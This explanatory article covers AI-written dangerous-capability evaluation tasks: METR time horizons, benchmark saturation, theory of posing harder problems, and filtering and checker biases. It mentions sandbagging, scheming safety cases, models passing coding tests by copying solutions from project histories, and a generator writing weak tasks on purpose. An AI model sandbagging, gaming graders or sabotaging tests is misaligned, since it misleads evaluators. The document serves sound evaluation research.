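# AI-written tests of dangerous capabilities: using today's models to draft harder evaluation tasks for their successors

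## Why evaluators are turning to AI-written tasks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Separate tests measure whether the model tends to do such things of its own accord. AI companies run dangerous-capability evaluations before they release new models, and so do outside bodies such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. Human specialists have written most of these tasks, but models now pass them faster than the specialists can write harder ones, so evaluators have begun using models to do part of the writing.

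### What a failed task shows

Developers use the results of dangerous-capability tests mainly to argue that a model is safe enough to release. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a framework for judging the risk that AI systems manipulate people, calls this an inability argument. It claims that the model could not carry out the dangerous action even if it had the motive and nothing else prevented it. The evidence can come directly from attempts at the action or indirectly from signs that the model lacks a skill the action requires.

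If anyone able to break into a hospital's network could also solve a certain practice exercise, then a model that fails the exercise could not break into the network. The failure is reassuring because it puts an upper bound on what the model can do. A pass doesn't show that the model could break in, because the real network has defenders and odd equipment that the exercise left out, and these may make it much harder. In biology, evaluators started with knowledge questions, then tested the troubleshooting of laboratory protocols, and then ran trials of whether a novice with an AI adviser can do the bench work. At each step a sceptic could reply to a pass that the real task is harder, so evaluators mostly respond to a pass by looking for a harder test.

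A failed exercise is good evidence that a model cannot carry out a dangerous act only if the exercise is no harder than the act and the model failed because it lacked the ability. The model might instead have held back on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, or have had poor tools or too little time, or the exercise might have been impossible. Google DeepMind had argued from test results that a model lacked the skills needed to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out a counter-case: the company had no proof that the model was not sandbagging, one set of tests was narrow, and the tests of stealth were less independent of one another than their number suggested. The counter-case adds that watching a model's behaviour from outside cannot, on its own, give enough assurance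 for a high-stakes release.

A model's failures give evaluators only a rough upper bound on its abilities, and once it passes every task in a set, they lose even that. Its scores would be the same whether it barely managed the hardest task or could do far more. Evaluators then can't use the results to rule out that the model is dangerous, though the results don't show that it is.

### The parts of a task

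Software tasks make harmless examples, and METR has published a lot about its own. One task in its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor (GPU). This takes a human specialist about eight hours. Apart from that figure, the details below are illustrative.

| Part | In the GPU task | What a fault does |
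| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Make the program at least ten times faster without changing its output | An unclear goal fails models that did sensible work |
| Environment | A computer with the program, sample data and a working GPU | A missing library can make the task impossible |
| Reference solution | A fast version that a specialist has already written | Without one, nobody knows that the target is within reach |
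| Grader | A script that times the new program and compares its output with the old | A loose script passes cheats; a strict one rejects correct work |
| Difficulty estimate | About eight hours for a specialist | A wrong figure puts the bound in the wrong place |

Several of these faults cause failed attempts, which are the evidence for the inability argument. An impossible task looks like a very hard one in the scores, so a flaw the evaluator doesn't notice makes the model look safer than it is.

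The difficulty estimate takes the most labour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each such timed human attempt is a baseline. With baselines in hand, METR runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

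p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

The time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier for a model than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's analysis also leaves out failed human attempts and uses rough estimates for tasks that no human completed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting the failures raises models' horizons by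 28 to 47 percent. The rate of improvement hardly changes, which is reassuring for forecasting, but an evaluator who wants to bound a particular model's capabilities needs the level to be right as well as the trend.

### How the hard tasks ran out

The tasks behind METR's first time-horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). To address this, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

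The relief was short. By early March, Ajeya Cotra of METR had reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra attributed the interval's width to near-saturation. In the formula above, the data determine *h* well when a model passes the shorter tasks and fails the longer ones, because the curve has to cross 50% somewhere between them. If the model passes nearly everything, the crossing point lies beyond the tasks, and a wide range of curves fit about equally well. Technical choices then start to matter. Correcting one statistical mistake, as described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. In May, METR posted a notice that measurements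 above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it had.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick upper bound on its capabilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. In June, METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5 with these tasks" and that it would need more hard, production-ready tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement was reasonable, but it was based on the trend from earlier models, weaknesses METR had noticed in the model's work, and information from Anthropic, rather than on a test the model had failed.

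METR extended its suite again in November 2026, adding more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks can restore the measurement for a while, though it is uncertain how long. Newsroom America also reports that, on the earlier plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that pace, a suite whose hardest tasks take a person 30 hours would need tasks of 240 hours, or six working weeks, a year later to stay equally far ahead. METR's own post on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

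Software is not a special case. In hacking, the founder of one security firm said that its agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks, as Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported. The widest survey covers general tests of language models, few of them about danger. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, took 60 widely used text benchmarks and asked of each whether the top five models' scores still differed by more than chance. Their index is

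S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S runs from 0 to 1, and values near 1 mean that the leaders have bunched together. On a test of 400 questions, scores of 90% and 88% give an index of about 0.96. If the fifth model scores 75% instead, the index drops to about 0.20. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 came out at 0.7 or above, the level that Akhtar and colleagues call high, and 14 of those at 0.9 or above.

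The count of 29 is sensitive to the index's settings. When the team changed them, fewer than half of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their ranking stayed much the same. The index also measures whether a benchmark separates the leading models, which is slightly different from whether it still bounds them. Five models that all scored 20% on a test would get a high value, and the test would still bound every one of them. (Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation.) It is therefore fair to say that nearly half of the benchmarks no longer separate the leaders, but not that nearly half no longer bound anything.

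The survey's findings on benchmark design bear more directly on who should write tasks. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, had resisted saturation despite long exposure. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did this. Fully synthetic benchmarks showed little saturation so far, but they were also young, and Akhtar and colleagues decline to read much into the result. Because the groups differ in age, the evidence suggests an advantage for expert curation but doesn't prove it. Larger tests also held up better, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Size still has a practical advantage, since more questions make it easier to distinguish models that perform similarly. A model can supply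 questions in bulk, but it is much less clear whether it can give them the quality that makes expert-written tests last.

### What experts cost

Early in 2026, Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated what it would take to time humans on a new set of tasks. Getting two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time. Chan thought this could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. A million dollars works out to a little over $300 an hour. Specialists at that level are also scarce, and some will fail the tasks, which adds hours without producing a usable completion time.

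Tests also take a long time to build, and more money does not recover that time. METR spent several researcher-years on the baselines for its earlier tasks and still did not get a complete set. It then built MirrorCode, a suite of long programming tasks, with the research group Epoch AI, but models had partly saturated it before the work was done. A test that takes a year to build has to be hard enough for models that do not exist when the work starts.

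An AI author would cut only some of these costs. A model can write instructions, set up an environment, and produce a solution and a grading script in very little time. But Chan's million dollars pays for timing people, and a machine-written task needs that as much as a handmade one if its difficulty is to be measured in human hours. It is cheaper to run existing models on the task and treat a low pass rate as a sign of difficulty, but this brings back the problem of impossible tasks, which have the lowest pass rates of all.

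### Three jobs for a model

Evaluators use models for three different jobs. The model doing any of these jobs is the generator, and the model that later takes the test is the target model.

The most ambitious job is drafting a new task from a description of a skill. The generator has to produce every part, including a reference solution, and nobody has shown beforehand that the task can be done. Drafting is the only one of these jobs that can extend a test to skills the old tasks don't cover.

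A more modest approach is to vary an existing task, called the seed task. In the GPU example, the generator might swap in a different program of similar size and adjust the solution to match. Target models whose training data included the original can no longer pass by reciting its answer, and the evaluator gets more items and a smaller margin of error. The maximum difficulty stays roughly the same, so variation does little for a suite that models can already pass without memorized answers.

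Hardening addresses the ceiling effect directly. The generator takes a task that models pass and changes it until they fail, perhaps by removing a hint, adding a requirement or joining two problems into one. It can build on the original solution, but a change that makes the target model fail may also break that solution. Someone then has to confirm that the new version can still be solved, and that it is difficult in a way that matters for the danger in question.

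### What the evidence has to settle

An obvious worry is that a model may only be able to write tasks it can also solve. Such tasks could not establish the upper limit of a successor's abilities if the successor is better at everything. There may be ways around this, since setting a problem is sometimes easier than solving it. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than factoring their product. It is an open question how much of hacking or laboratory biology is also easier to set as a problem than to solve, and the method's usefulness depends heavily on the answer.

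Blind spots in the generator would be a problem even if circularity turned out to be harmless. A generator draws on what it has learned, and its tasks will leave out any kind of attack it never comes up with. Target models from the same company may have similar tendencies, and so may do better on its tasks than on tasks from other sources, which is called self-bias. An evaluator could then have a thousand sound tasks and still miss the same large category of attacks in every batch.

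The amount of expert checking still needed matters partly because of money. Using models to draft tasks saves little if a specialist has to spend as long verifying a task as writing one. Checking is already a problem for finished benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch AI's latest reviews had verified one benchmark and found three flawed, while four others could not be judged because too little information about them had been published. METR gathered more direct evidence when it tested models as designers of evaluations and asked experts to judge what the models wrote.

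Unlike the GPU task, a realistic task about pathogens or power stations might hurt people if it leaked. Its reference solution would be more likely to, because it is a worked answer to a dangerous question. A generator that writes thousands of such tasks also writes thousands of these solutions. Somebody has to store them and decide who may read them, and the specialists who check them must see material that the safeguards are meant to keep out of circulation.

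## Can a model write a task harder than it can solve? The theory

The worry that AI-written tests are circular comes down to a short argument.

1. A generator can write and check a task only if it could solve that task itself.
2. A successor can solve everything the generator can.
3. So a successor will pass every sound task the generator writes, and those tasks can't put an upper bound on its abilities.

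The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise that successors can do whatever their predecessors could is roughly true, though a newer model is sometimes worse at a particular thing. Most of the dispute is about the other premise, that a generator must be able to solve the tasks it writes and checks.

*Hallucination Stations* (2025) defends the claim about checking. A language model does a limited amount of computation in answering a prompt of a given length. The paper argues that if a prompt requires a more complex computation than that, the model will generally get it wrong, and that it can't verify someone else's answer for the same reason. Extra reasoning steps don't help much on this view, because each step has the same limit and the model can't take enough of them. The argument is somewhat convincing for a model working unaided. It is less so for AI agents, which the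 paper also covers, because an agent can use an ordinary program to do the computation. Many answers also take far less work to check than to find.

### Posing and solving

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) imagines the later career of Professor Grouse, the schoolteacher who told the young Gauss's class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and saw Gauss answer at once. Grouse wants revenge, so he needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can show to the class afterwards. Because Gauss is cleverer, Grouse is in the same position as a model writing tasks for a more capable successor.

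Whether Grouse can win depends on facts about computation that nobody has proved, and Impagliazzo describes the possibilities as different worlds. In Algorithmica, any answer that is easy to check is also easy to find, so Grouse has no chance and the circularity objection is correct for every task with a quick grader. In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find, so Grouse might spend a week looking for a problem that Gauss could solve in a day. In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce hard problems but can't solve them either. Grouse wins in Minicrypt, where there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. He picks a number x, uses a one-way function f to compute y = f(x), and asks Gauss for any input that gives y.

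The real world seems to be at least as favorable to Grouse as Minicrypt is, because modern cryptography depends on one-way functions and appears to work. Impagliazzo warns against treating this as settled. For example, people were confident that factoring is hard because nobody had found a fast method in about twenty years.

A task writer can guarantee that a task is solvable by generating it together with its solution, as Grouse does in Minicrypt. In *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020) point out that the writer can instead use a type of problem that always has a solution. For example, any 20 different whole numbers between 1 and 49,999 form more than a million groups, and every group adds up to less than a million, so two different groups must have the same total. Finding two such groups is a solvable task even if nobody has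 done it yet. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam prove that if hard problems of the relevant kind exist at all, at least one of these two approaches produces hard problems. An evaluator can therefore insist on solvable tasks without having to accept easy ones, although the number puzzle comes without a reference solution.

These theorems are about problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and exactly, as the size of the problems grows without limit. Some of computer security is similar, because it is easier to put a flaw into a program than to find one, and a grader can test an attack by running it. Laboratory biology looks more like Pessiland. A model can easily write a question about which of two changes to a harmless protocol would improve the yield, but somebody may have to do the experiment to learn the answer.

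There is also direct evidence that models can write puzzles they can't solve. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) had 18 models set each other programming puzzles, and counted a puzzle as valid only if the model that wrote it supplied a working solution. For 5% of the valid puzzles, neither the opponent nor the model that wrote the puzzle, when it came back without its notes, found a solution. These puzzles refute the premise as a universal rule, but it still holds as a rule of thumb, because the models that were better at solving were mostly better at setting too (the rank correlation was 0.81). *BenchEvolver* (2026), a system for hardening coding problems, also found that models did worse on the versions they had hardened than on the originals.

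### Where the extra difficulty can come from

The simplest method is to choose the answer first and build the task from it. For example, multiplying 7 by 3, subtracting 4, doubling the result and adding 5 gives 39, and the task is to find a sequence of operations that turns 7 into 39. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma et al., 2025) uses tasks of this type and grades them by carrying out whatever sequence the solver proposes. The solver doesn't have to find the original sequence. If "add 32" is allowed, it can finish in one step, so the original sequence only puts an upper limit on the task's difficulty.

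*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) plants rules instead of numbers. A solver sees a few examples of a rule, infers the rule and applies it to a new case. The generator writes one program that applies the rule and another that undoes it. One rule takes a list of 14 items, numbered from 0 to 13, and moves item *i* to position 3*i*, going back to 0 after 13. Multiplying by 5 in the same way undoes this, because 3 × 5 = 15, which is one full circuit plus 1. If running both programs in turn returns every input unchanged, no two inputs can share an output. Ma and colleagues prove that a task passing this check has a unique solution.

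The guarantee doesn't exclude trivial rules, such as one that changes nothing, so Ma and colleagues use another model to remove them. It also ensures a unique answer only once the rule is known, and the solver has to guess the rule from a handful of examples that several rules may fit.

Planting an answer doesn't make a task hard, either. A well-studied case is satisfiability, in which a solver must set true-or-false variables to meet every condition in a long list. The obvious way to plant an answer is to choose the settings first, generate conditions at random and throw away any that the chosen settings break. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) reports that puzzles made this way are typically easy for local search, which starts from a guess and improves it in small steps. Conditions on three variables show why. Each condition requires at least one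 of its three variables to have a stated value, so there are eight ways to write it, and the planted answer breaks only one of them. Any given variable appears with its planted value in four of the remaining seven, or 57%. With enough conditions, a solver can therefore find the answer more or less by counting which value appears more often for each variable.

*Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols* (2023) describes similar failures in puzzles drawn from physics. Some puzzles may be solvable by inspection. Others are hard for local search, but Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, solves them quickly. This second kind should particularly worry an evaluator, because a task that every current model fails can still be trivial for a successor that knows a different method.

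Planting, when it works, produces tasks that are hard because they require searching or reversing a process. The strongest puzzle-setters in Henniger and Poesia's tournament favoured puzzles built on ciphers and hash functions (which scramble data irreversibly). These puzzles are hard but fair. But intruders usually get round a cipher without breaking it, so a model's failure to reverse a hash function is weak evidence about whether it could break into a network.

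A generator can also join easy steps into a long chain. Planning one train connection is simple, but a journey with 100 connections, where each departure depends on the last arrival, gives the solver 100 chances to make a mistake. If a solver gets each step right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it completes 10 steps correctly 90% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. The generator may be no more reliable, but it can check each connection against the timetable before adding the next. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested the leading models of the time on tasks that were easy but tedious for people, and the models failed every type of task once it was long or complex enough.

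The difficulty of a chain is easy to adjust. Dsouza and colleagues let models choose settings such as the size of a board and the number of moves, while a conventional simulator worked out the right answers. The resulting pass rates were on average 5 to 13 percentage points away from the ones requested. The models choosing the settings were newer than the model being tested, so this doesn't show that a model can do the same for its successor. Chains may also not stay hard. A successor that is right 99.9% of the time per step would complete a 100-step chain about 90% of the time, and one that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better still.

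*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people who write computer tasks for AI agents, argues that making a task bigger doesn't make it better, because "real difficulty is conceptual". That is good advice for general tests of reasoning but too strict for tests of dangerous capabilities. A serious network intrusion is a long chain of steps, and a model that reliably loses track after 50 steps can't carry one out. Length is therefore a fair source of difficulty if the dangerous act is at least as long as the task, although making a task longer can't test a step that the generator doesn't know.

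Hiding information gives the generator a different advantage. It could write the accounts of an imaginary shop, alter one invoice and ask which one it altered. The generator knows the answer because it made the change, while the solver has to compare the records. This makes the task hard to investigate, and investigation is much of what security researchers do when they look for flaws in code. Adding more records isn't enough to make the task hard, since models can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, according to the guide to terminal tasks. The clues also have to be sufficient, because if the altered invoice agrees with all the other records, the solver can only guess.

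Human test-writers make that mistake too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks that AI companies long used to report progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one task that asks for a new feature and has hidden tests that look for a function called "get_annotation". The instructions never mention that name, so a working solution fails if its function is called something else.

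The remaining possibility is to give the generator more time or better tools than the solver. A generator with a computer can go through every position of a small sliding-tile puzzle, choose the one that needs the most moves, and set it for a solver that has to work by hand. This is like Grouse in Heuristica, who takes a week to find a problem that occupies Gauss for a day. Such tasks are hard relative to the solver's time and tools, so a failure bounds only what the solver can do within those limits. A real attacker would take the extra time and use the computer, so the evaluator has to give the target model at least the time and tools an attacker would have, and give the generator even more. That is feasible for short tasks but may not be for tasks that are meant to take weeks.

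None of these methods lets a generator deliberately write a task that requires a technique nobody has conceived, though it may do so by accident. Henniger and Poesia note that even open mathematical problems fit their puzzle format, and a planted puzzle could turn out to need a new idea. But the generator can't choose which new idea, or tell whether a dangerous act would depend on it. It may also cover a narrower range than the human literature. The models Ma and colleagues used, for example, wrote much simpler tasks about three-dimensional grids than about flat grids or lists. If a successor invents a new class of attack, a test made from variations on the old classes will not reveal it. Human authors can't write tests for unimagined attacks either, so this limits what a model's failure on any test can show.

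### Why keeping the failures collects broken tasks

All of these methods produce drafts of uncertain difficulty, and the usual way to find the hard ones is to run an existing model on them and keep the tasks it fails. This has a serious statistical drawback. Suppose that a share *f* of the drafts is flawed, that the model fails a flawed draft with probability *a*, and that it fails a sound one with probability *b*. Of N drafts, the evaluator keeps N*fa* flawed ones and N(1 − *f*)*b* sound ones, so the flawed share of the final test is

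fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

Impossible tasks have *a* = 1, because the model always fails them. If 10% of 1,000 drafts are impossible and the model fails 5% of the sound ones, the evaluator keeps 100 impossible tasks and 45 sound ones, so 69% of the tasks in the test are impossible.

| Impossible drafts | Sound drafts the model fails | Impossible tasks kept | Sound tasks kept | Broken share of the test |
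| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 2% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 2% | 1% | 20 | 10 | 67% |

If the model fails 5% of sound tasks, cutting the share of flawed drafts from 10% to 2% helps a lot but still leaves more than a quarter of the test broken. For only 10% of the test to be broken, no more than about one draft in 180 could be impossible. The bottom half of the table is more worrying because it shows that, with the same generator and the same rate of flaws, the test gets worse as the filtering model gets better. Evaluators want new tasks because models pass nearly everything, which is also when few sound drafts survive the filter.

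The same thing happens to tests that people wrote. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, and in 18.8% they checked for things that weren't in the instructions. Three experts had reviewed every problem before it went into the set. Epoch AI had estimated that roughly 5 to 10% of the whole set was invalid, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI evidently applied a stricter standard, because the 82 or so flawed problems in its audit would alone make up 16% of the set. Even by that standard, the audited problems may have been up to three and a half times as likely to be flawed as the set in general.

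The 100 impossible tasks in the worked example would make a successor look much safer than it is. Even if it solved all 45 sound tasks, it would score only 45 out of 145, or 31%.

Tasks with shortcuts have the opposite effect. Suppose a test has 100 sound tasks, of which a successor can solve 20, and another 50 that it can pass by a trick. The successor scores 47%, although its real success rate is 20%. OpenAI found something like this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the audit had marked as almost impossible. In its reasoning on one problem, the model used the software's later release notes to fill in a detail missing from the instructions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew its support in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken too. The firm Artificial Analysis had already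 dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Impossible tasks are worse for an inability argument than tasks with shortcuts. A shortcut produces a surprising pass, which gives the evaluator a reason to look more closely, whereas failure on an impossible task is the result the developer hoped for. Filtering removes tasks with shortcuts that the current model finds, but it keeps every impossible task and any task with a shortcut that only a successor will find.

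One remedy is to discard tasks that the model never passes. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this by sampling ten answers to each hardened question and requiring an average score above zero. The rule works less well if a solver can guess. On a question with three possible answers, random guessing gets at least one of ten attempts right 98% of the time, so a broken question will usually survive. Where guessing is impossible, the rule throws out sound tasks that are entirely beyond the current model, which are the ones most likely to set an upper bound on its successor's ability.

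*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a method from the design of school exams. The method uses the pattern of answers across many models to flag suspicious questions for experts to review. For example, a question that strong models fail more often than weak ones is probably flawed. This should save experts much time on tasks of middling difficulty. But if every model fails a task, there is no pattern to use, and the evaluator needs another way to establish that the task is solvable.

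### Why a second model is a weak check

The cheapest other way is to ask more models. An evaluator might have two models review every draft and accept those that both judge to be sound. This helps only to the extent that the reviewers miss different flaws. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

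p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker checker also makes every error the better one makes, both accept 5%, so adding the weaker checker doesn't help. At a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' written verdicts, both accept 2.1%, about four times the independent figure.

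The models they tested had higher error rates than this. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13% of the false statements. If two such models reviewed the drafts in the worked example and accepted all the sound ones, 13 impossible tasks would get through along with the 45 sound ones, and 22% of the test would still be broken. That is a big improvement on 69%, but still a poor basis for a safety claim. The statements were also short and factual, and judging whether a complicated task is solvable is probably harder.

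Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different model families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint errors rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so models' judgments may be becoming less independent as the models improve.

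Large panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts *k* voters whose errors have average correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent voters:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they agreed. People often disagreed among themselves about these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. The figure of about two votes shouldn't be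 applied directly to checking tasks, but there is no obvious reason to expect models to be much more independent there.

Unanimous failure is just as hard to interpret. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. On one of these, they all gave the same wrong answer out of nine available. That could be a mistake they all share or an error in the answer key, and another vote wouldn't settle which.

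Evidence from outside the models is stronger. Running a reference solution shows that at least one solution passes the grader, regardless of any model's assessment of the task, which is the main advantage of planting an answer. It doesn't show that the grader accepts other correct solutions or that the instructions are clear, as the missing function name in SWE-bench Verified illustrates. Gorbett and colleagues also suggest an easy partial test: give the same checkers a claim and its opposite separately. If two checkers both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they share an error, and the evaluator can see this without knowing any arithmetic. An evaluator could likewise ask separately whether a task is solvable and whether it is impossible. The test won't detect checkers that consistently get both answers wrong.

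Using an older model to grade its successor's answers adds another bias. Kim and colleagues found that a model judge overrates weaker models because it accepts mistakes it would also make. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong. Since a successor is stronger than its grader, it will tend to look less capable than it is.

A generator might also write poor tasks on purpose, for instance to make a later model look harmless. The task-generation experiments described above did not test for this, so they provide no evidence either way.

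## Experiments in making existing tests harder

A model that makes an existing task harder can build on a solution that already works. Researchers have tried this on programming problems, customer-service exercises and questions about documents, where mistakes do little harm and a program can usually grade the answers. None of these experiments used a test of a dangerous capability, so the results show only how well the method works in fairly easy conditions.

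### Changing the solution before the question

*BenchEvolver*, a system that researchers at Berkeley and Tsinghua University published in June 2026, makes harder versions of problems from LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest exercises on which leading models average above 90%. A model called the proposer first rewrites a problem's reference solution so that it computes something harder, then writes a question and hidden tests to match. This reverses the obvious approach of writing a harder question and then looking for a solution.

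One seed task, "Copy Arrays", gives the solver a list of numbers and a lowest and highest allowed value for each position. The solver has to count the new lists that stay within those limits and go up and down by the same amounts as the original. Every valid new list is therefore the original with the same number added to every position. For example, if the list is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the limits are 1–10, 2–9, 3–8 and 4–7, the first position allows an addition of 0 to 9, the second 0 to 7, the third 0 to 5 and the fourth 0 to 3. Only 0, 1, 2 and 3 suit all four positions, so the answer is 4. A program can find the answer in one pass through the list.

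To create the new task, "XOR-Linked Sequence", the proposer replaced the differences between neighbouring numbers with XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. A valid list still depends on a single starting number *x*, but the values of *x* that suit a given position no longer form an unbroken range, so the solver can't find *x* by overlapping the ranges. For example, if a position requires *x* XOR 2 to be 1 or 2, then *x* can be 0 or 3 but not 1 or 2. Trying every *x* would take far too long, because there can be about a billion candidates and 100,000 positions to check for each. The solver needs a different algorithm, which works through *x* one binary digit at a time.

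The next stage, the evaluator, checks that the question, solution and tests all describe the same task. It asks a model that sees only the question to write a slow program that tries every possibility, and separately to work out the sample answers. If these disagree with the reference solution, the system tries to repair whichever part seems wrong, and rejects the task after three failed repairs. This is a good way to catch vague wording, because a model that never saw the solution is likely to read a vague question differently. But the slow program runs out of time on large inputs, so an error in the reference solution that appears only on those inputs could get through.

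Tasks that pass go to a panel of two target models, which make four attempts each. The pass rate is the share of the eight attempts that pass every hidden test. The system accepts a task if it is at least one difficulty level above the seed and no easier than its immediate parent, unless a model acting as judge labels the difficulty artificial. An accepted task becomes the parent of the next one. The proposer gets up to ten tries per seed, along with a memory of failed changes and the panel's mistakes. A second memory covers all the seeds and is used to keep the proposer from repeating the same trick across them.

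Several rounds can change a problem substantially. One seed problem is to find the largest value that appears only once in a list. After one round, the task is to find that value for many different stretches of a list, and after two, to find it for paths through a branching tree.

In the main comparison, GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one accepted task for 45 of 65 seeds, Gemini-3-Flash for 48, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 36. Gemini-3.1-Pro, working against a stronger panel, succeeded with 23 of 30 seeds. Claude Opus 4.7, running as a coding agent, later reviewed the accepted tasks and judged 90% to 98% of them valid, depending on the generator.

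The order of work seems to matter a lot. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the question first, it succeeded with only 29 of the 65 seeds, and Opus judged 79% of the results valid. With the solution written first, the share judged valid was 86% without the memory and 98% with it, so part of the gain comes from learning from rejected attempts.

The team also hardened SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks. One original task is to write a program that simulates a swinging pendulum. In the harder version, the solver gets a few measurements of a moving system and must work out the starting state and the unknown constants in the equations. Trying every possibility is rarely feasible in science, so the check is looser. A model attempts the task three times from the question alone, and the task is kept if the best attempt passes at least half of the tests. The researchers say this check is meant to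 find gaps in the instructions, not to confirm that the science is correct. If the model misunderstands the physics, its reference solution and its independent attempts may all contain the same mistake. Opus still judged 89% to 98% of these tasks valid.

The researchers don't report how much the hardening itself cost. The panel makes eight attempts at each task that passes the checks, so a single seed can use up to 80 attempts, plus the calls that write and repair the tasks. The process takes a lot of computation but very little human labour.

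### Whether the generator has to be the stronger model

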